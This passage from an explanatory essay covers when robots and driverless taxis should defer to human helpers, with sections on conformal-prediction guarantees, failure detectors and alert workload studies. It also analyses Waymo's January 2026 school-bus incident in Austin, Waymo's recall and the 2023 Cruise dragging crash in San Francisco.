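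The guarantee is also an average over all situations. Suppose a robot faces 900 routine situations and 100 dangerous ones. If the set contains the correct option in 92% of the routine situations but only 22% of the dangerous ones, it still contains the correct option in 85% of situations overall. A plant should therefore calibrate high-risk tasks separately.

Very strict guarantees need many labelled examples. With 400 examples, the lowest error rate the basic method can guarantee is 1 in 401, unless it keeps every option and so asks a human every time. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take 999,999 examples. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 simple examples, so labelling 999,999 at that speed would take around 3,750 hours.

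Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain in the set, while keeping the guarantee. This makes the robot less tiring to work with, but the guarantee still covers only situations like those in the calibration examples.

### When conditions change

New lighting, a worn gripper or an unfamiliar valve can make the old examples a poor guide. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used conformal prediction to set off an alarm when a two-armed robot behaves unusually. They warn that wear, sensor drift, different operators and changed surroundings can invalidate the method's statistical guarantee.

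Their guarantee also limits only false alarms, not missed failures, because they calibrated the alarm on normal runs. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares its own method with conformal thresholds that limit missed calls for help to 20%, but again only if the new data resemble the calibration data. Buyers of a system with a "statistical guarantee" should therefore ask which error it limits.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested a failure detector under changed conditions. The detector reads a robot controller's internal state, and they ran it on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. With the controller π0, the detector scored 0.41, lower than the 0.73 it would have scored by calling every run a failure.

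Adding deliberately disturbed runs to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still worse than a permanent alarm. With a related controller, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 that a permanent alarm would have scored. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, because a permanent alarm gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, and the detector's scores are averages over nine settings, some of which were probably poor. Even so, a detector that performs well in the laboratory could be nearly useless in a rearranged workshop.

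*When Environments Shift* (2026) tries to preserve the guarantee by generating artificial data that resemble the new conditions. The method worked in a simulator, including in environments the system had not seen before. It has not yet been shown to work for a real robot whose conditions change in ways nobody thought to simulate. For now, a plant should collect new examples after any major change, and send more cases to a human until it has them.

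### What interruptions cost

The burden of a question is hard to estimate because it depends on what else the person is doing. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* with 20 people, each supervising a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly. They could help the robot by marking a point on the map for it to walk to.

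Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it decided when to send alerts using a policy learned from earlier simulated missions. Training that policy included predicting how well the robot would do alone and how much human help would achieve. These two predictions correspond roughly to the robot's accuracy and the human's reliability in Pathak and Krishna's formula.

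| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts were fewer and more useful. Differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. People found the sessions without alerts the most demanding, apparently because they had to keep watching the robot. Occasional interruptions can therefore save effort, so a plant that counts only the time spent answering may overestimate the effort a question adds.

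But 10.7 alerts in ten minutes is still about one a minute. A person supervising five such robots would get an alert every 11 seconds, and more than a third of those alerts would lead to no useful help. At that rate, an operator might well start confirming requests without looking, as nurses do with familiar medicines.

People may also refuse to help or fail to respond. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot that accounts for this when deciding who should do a step. It multiplies the time a person would need by a factor for the value of human effort, then divides by the chance that the person will agree. If a step takes a person 20 seconds, the factor is 3 and the chance is 50%, the result is 120. If the robot's own expected time is 90 seconds, which is lower, it would try the step itself.

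This is sensible for tidying a kitchen but would be dangerous for a safety check, because the robot would do more alone when the operator is less likely to respond. A high-risk task should stay open if the operator doesn't respond. Yu and colleagues also assume that people never make mistakes once they agree to help, so their formula needs the error rates that Pathak and Krishna include.

Learning when to alert a human would be harder for deciding when a task is complete than for exploration. Jiang and colleagues' robot could measure its progress continuously by the area it had covered, and it is easy to see when a robot is stuck. A robot that has left a valve a quarter turn loose may show no sign of trouble, so neither a fixed threshold nor a learned policy based on visible progress would alert anyone. For such a task, the plant's rules should require the check every time, however well the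 robot seems to be doing.

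## Robotaxis: when the remote human gives the wrong answer

A driverless taxi that has stopped for a hazard must decide when the hazard is over. If a school bus is picking up children, the taxi's task is to wait, and it marks that task complete by driving on. Driving on while children may still be crossing is a false completion. Continuing to wait after the bus has folded in its stop signs is a false alarm, which mostly wastes time.

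Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom the cars can consult. The assistant works in an office and gives the car information or advice while its software continues to drive. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked for this help in front of a school bus and got a wrong answer. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco mistakenly moved after a collision without first asking anyone.

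### Austin, 12 January 2026

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

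Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. There was no crash.

Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, drivers who broke the law helped make the software less certain that it had to wait.

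These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear before 2027. The report may explain what the agent saw and why they answered "No".

### One person and one word

The question combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the agent thought the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that the agent recognised the bus but missed its signals. Two separate questions would have shown which mistake the agent made. If the screen offered only "yes" and "no", an agent with a poor view had to guess.

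The agent had probably not been watching when the car stopped. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey that agents don't monitor particular cars. They take requests from a common pool and usually spend only seconds on each one. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles.

Waymo trains and tests its agents for each type of request, and after a mistake it immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they have retrained. These measures may well reduce errors, but they apply before or after an agent answers. Neither McNamara nor the NTSB mentions a second person who checks an answer before the car uses it. Waymo measures agents' speed as well as their accuracy, and measuring speed could encourage hasty answers.

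The car itself is supposed to be the main protection against a wrong answer. McNamara wrote that the software can reject advice and refuses unsafe suggested paths. In his example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. That kind of refusal works when something is in the way, but in Austin the lane past the bus may have been empty, so the car would have had no physical reason to reject the agent's answer.

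It may also be harder for the software to reject a wrong fact than a dangerous path. If the software accepted that there was no bus with active signals, its rule about waiting for such buses would no longer have applied. This is only a possible explanation, because the NTSB hasn't published how the software used the answer.

Other companies describe similar protections. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if a remote specialist doesn't respond, Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This protects against a missing answer, but in Austin the remote human gave a wrong one.

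### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey had written to seven companies in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven assured him their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin incident casts doubt on those assurances.

Lack of a US driving licence and outdated images from a slow connection, two possibilities also raised in the report, both seem unlikely to explain the agent's error. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay from its US centres as 150 milliseconds, which would hardly have mattered because the stop arms were still out when the car passed.

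Every company refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. McNamara called Waymo's figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is not very informative, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but outsiders also don't know how often agents are wrong when a car does use their answer, which is the figure that matters most in Austin. The human's reliability limits how much asking can help, as it did with the robot arms that asked for a diagnosis.

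### When the car and the human disagree

An agent who is rarely wrong overall can be wrong much more often when contradicting the car. Suppose, for illustration, that agents answer wrongly 2% of the time, whatever the right answer is, and that in 1,000 encounters the car's sensors give an accurate estimate of a 90% chance that the signals are active. The signals are active in 900 encounters, and the agent wrongly answers "No" in 18 of them. They are inactive in the other 100, and the agent rightly answers "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, or about 16%.

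The table shows the chance that the signals are still active after one or two agents have answered "No". As with hospital checks, high dependence means that half the time the second agent copies the first agent's answer.

| Car's estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After two, unrelated errors | After two, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% | 9% |
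| 99% | 67% | 4% | 51% |

A single answer from the remote agent is usually enough when the car is completely uncertain, but an agent who contradicts a car that is 99% confident is probably wrong. This calculation assumes that the car and the agent make unrelated errors, which is optimistic if low sun dazzles the camera they both rely on. It also assumes that the car's estimates are accurate, and nobody outside Waymo knows what the car in Austin had estimated.

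A sensible rule would therefore let the car move only when its software and the agent both identify the signals as inactive. If they disagree, the car should stay where it is while a second agent reviews the case. That agent should see the video but not the first answer, just as a nurse checking a dose shouldn't see a colleague's result first.

Under a stricter rule, the car would wait until it detected that the arms had folded in or the bus had left, even if an agent answered "No."

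### What waiting would have cost

On East Oltorf Street, waiting would not have delayed law-abiding traffic, because the driver behind the Waymo also had to stop for the bus. Waiting causes unnecessary delay only when the car is wrong, for example when it mistakes an empty parked bus for one that is loading.

| Change | Would it have kept the car in place? | Cost in blocked traffic |
|---|---|---|
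| A second agent has to agree | Only if that agent noticed the signals | Some extra seconds per question |
| The car waits if it and the agent disagree | Yes, if its sensors still showed active signals | The time a second agent needs to settle the case |
| The car waits until the arms fold or the bus leaves | Yes, if it still recognised the bus | Possibly many minutes behind a parked bus |

Waymo mentions thousands of school bus encounters a week but gives no exact number. If there were 5,000 and a second agent spent ten seconds on each, the extra work would take about 14 of the 11,760 hours a week that seventy agents on duty around the clock provide. If the car also mistook a parked bus for an active one in 1% of encounters, and a senior agent needed two minutes to sort out each case, cars across the fleet would block lanes for a total of 100 minutes a week. These rates are invented, but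 they would have to be far worse for waiting for school buses to add much work or delay.

The same default could be dangerous elsewhere. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car away. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco. Stopping in a traffic lane is a safe way to wait only as long as nobody urgently needs the lane. The rule therefore has to specify the hazard it applies to and include an exception for when an ambulance can't get past.

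A signal from the bus would avoid much of this. School Bus Fleet also mentions a commercial system that lets a stopping bus send a warning to approaching drivers. If a robotaxi could receive that signal, it would have a second check that doesn't depend on the car's camera or a person in Michigan. But a bus without a working transmitter would send nothing, so the car couldn't treat the lack of a signal as permission to go.

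### A recall that didn't end the problem

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses even when no human had given a wrong answer. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in December 2025, attributes this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

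The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. The company knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

The January incident came eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The revised priority can help only if the software treats the signals as active, and a human's "No" may have prevented that. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote agents played around stopped school buses and what criteria a car or an agent could use to decide to proceed.

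On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that it wanted to find out why. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent, so the Austin error could be a rare case or one of many.

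### Waymo's reply

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News in January that the events under investigation involved no collisions. He said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that he was confident they did so better than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo told Reuters in November that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

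The comparison with humans is reasonable in principle, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars. But Waymo has far fewer cars in Austin than there are human drivers, so the totals alone don't show which group does better. A fair comparison would use each group's violations per stopped bus encountered. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, so it isn't strong evidence either.

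The lack of collisions is good news but only weak evidence of safety. CBS News reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January. If two dozen illegal passes caused no collisions, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of such passes end in one. The true figure is probably much lower, since the cars' sensors still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. But the law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from a spot that neither a driver nor a sensor can see.

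The months without a citation are more encouraging, although they include the summer holidays. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. A drop in citations is therefore better evidence of improvement in Austin than in cities without cameras.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo declined because it believed its software update was sufficient. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route the cars away from stopped buses. Each of these options would have cost Waymo some business or money for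 a few months, but wouldn't have relied on a remote agent to recognise a school bus.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash began when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman beneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is normally sensible after a minor side impact, because a stopped car can cause another crash, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

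The car determined without human input whether the collision was over and whether it was safe to move. A human might have prevented the dragging, since the analysis found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. But the car began to pull over within seconds, so a remote agent could have helped only if it had stayed still until someone had looked.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. The recall notice attributed the problem to the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. The remedy was an update that makes the car remain stationary after certain kinds of crash instead of pulling over. Remaining stationary is right when a person may be trapped, but the software apparently still has to recognise which crashes require this.

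Cruise's car needed to ask remote staff for help and didn't, while Waymo's car in Austin asked and got an answer that made it less safe. Responding to the Cruise crash only by having cars ask remote staff more questions would create more chances for the Austin error, but responding to Austin by letting cars ignore remote staff could lead to another car moving while someone is underneath. Both cars had already stopped, and the harm or danger came from moving again too soon.

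McNamara wrote that a Waymo alert asks remote staff to confirm that a collision has occurred, and that the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. He didn't say whether the car must first establish that nobody is underneath, and confirming the collision wouldn't show whether anyone is there.

The response to a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 went better. A Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. The agent was in Novi, like the one who had answered "No" eleven days earlier.

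On a fast road, a car stopped in its lane for long may be in too much danger. For such cases, Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. At that speed, a car takes about seven seconds to cover 20 feet, the distance the Cruise car dragged the woman. That might give someone at the scene time to shout, but the agent should look under the car first.
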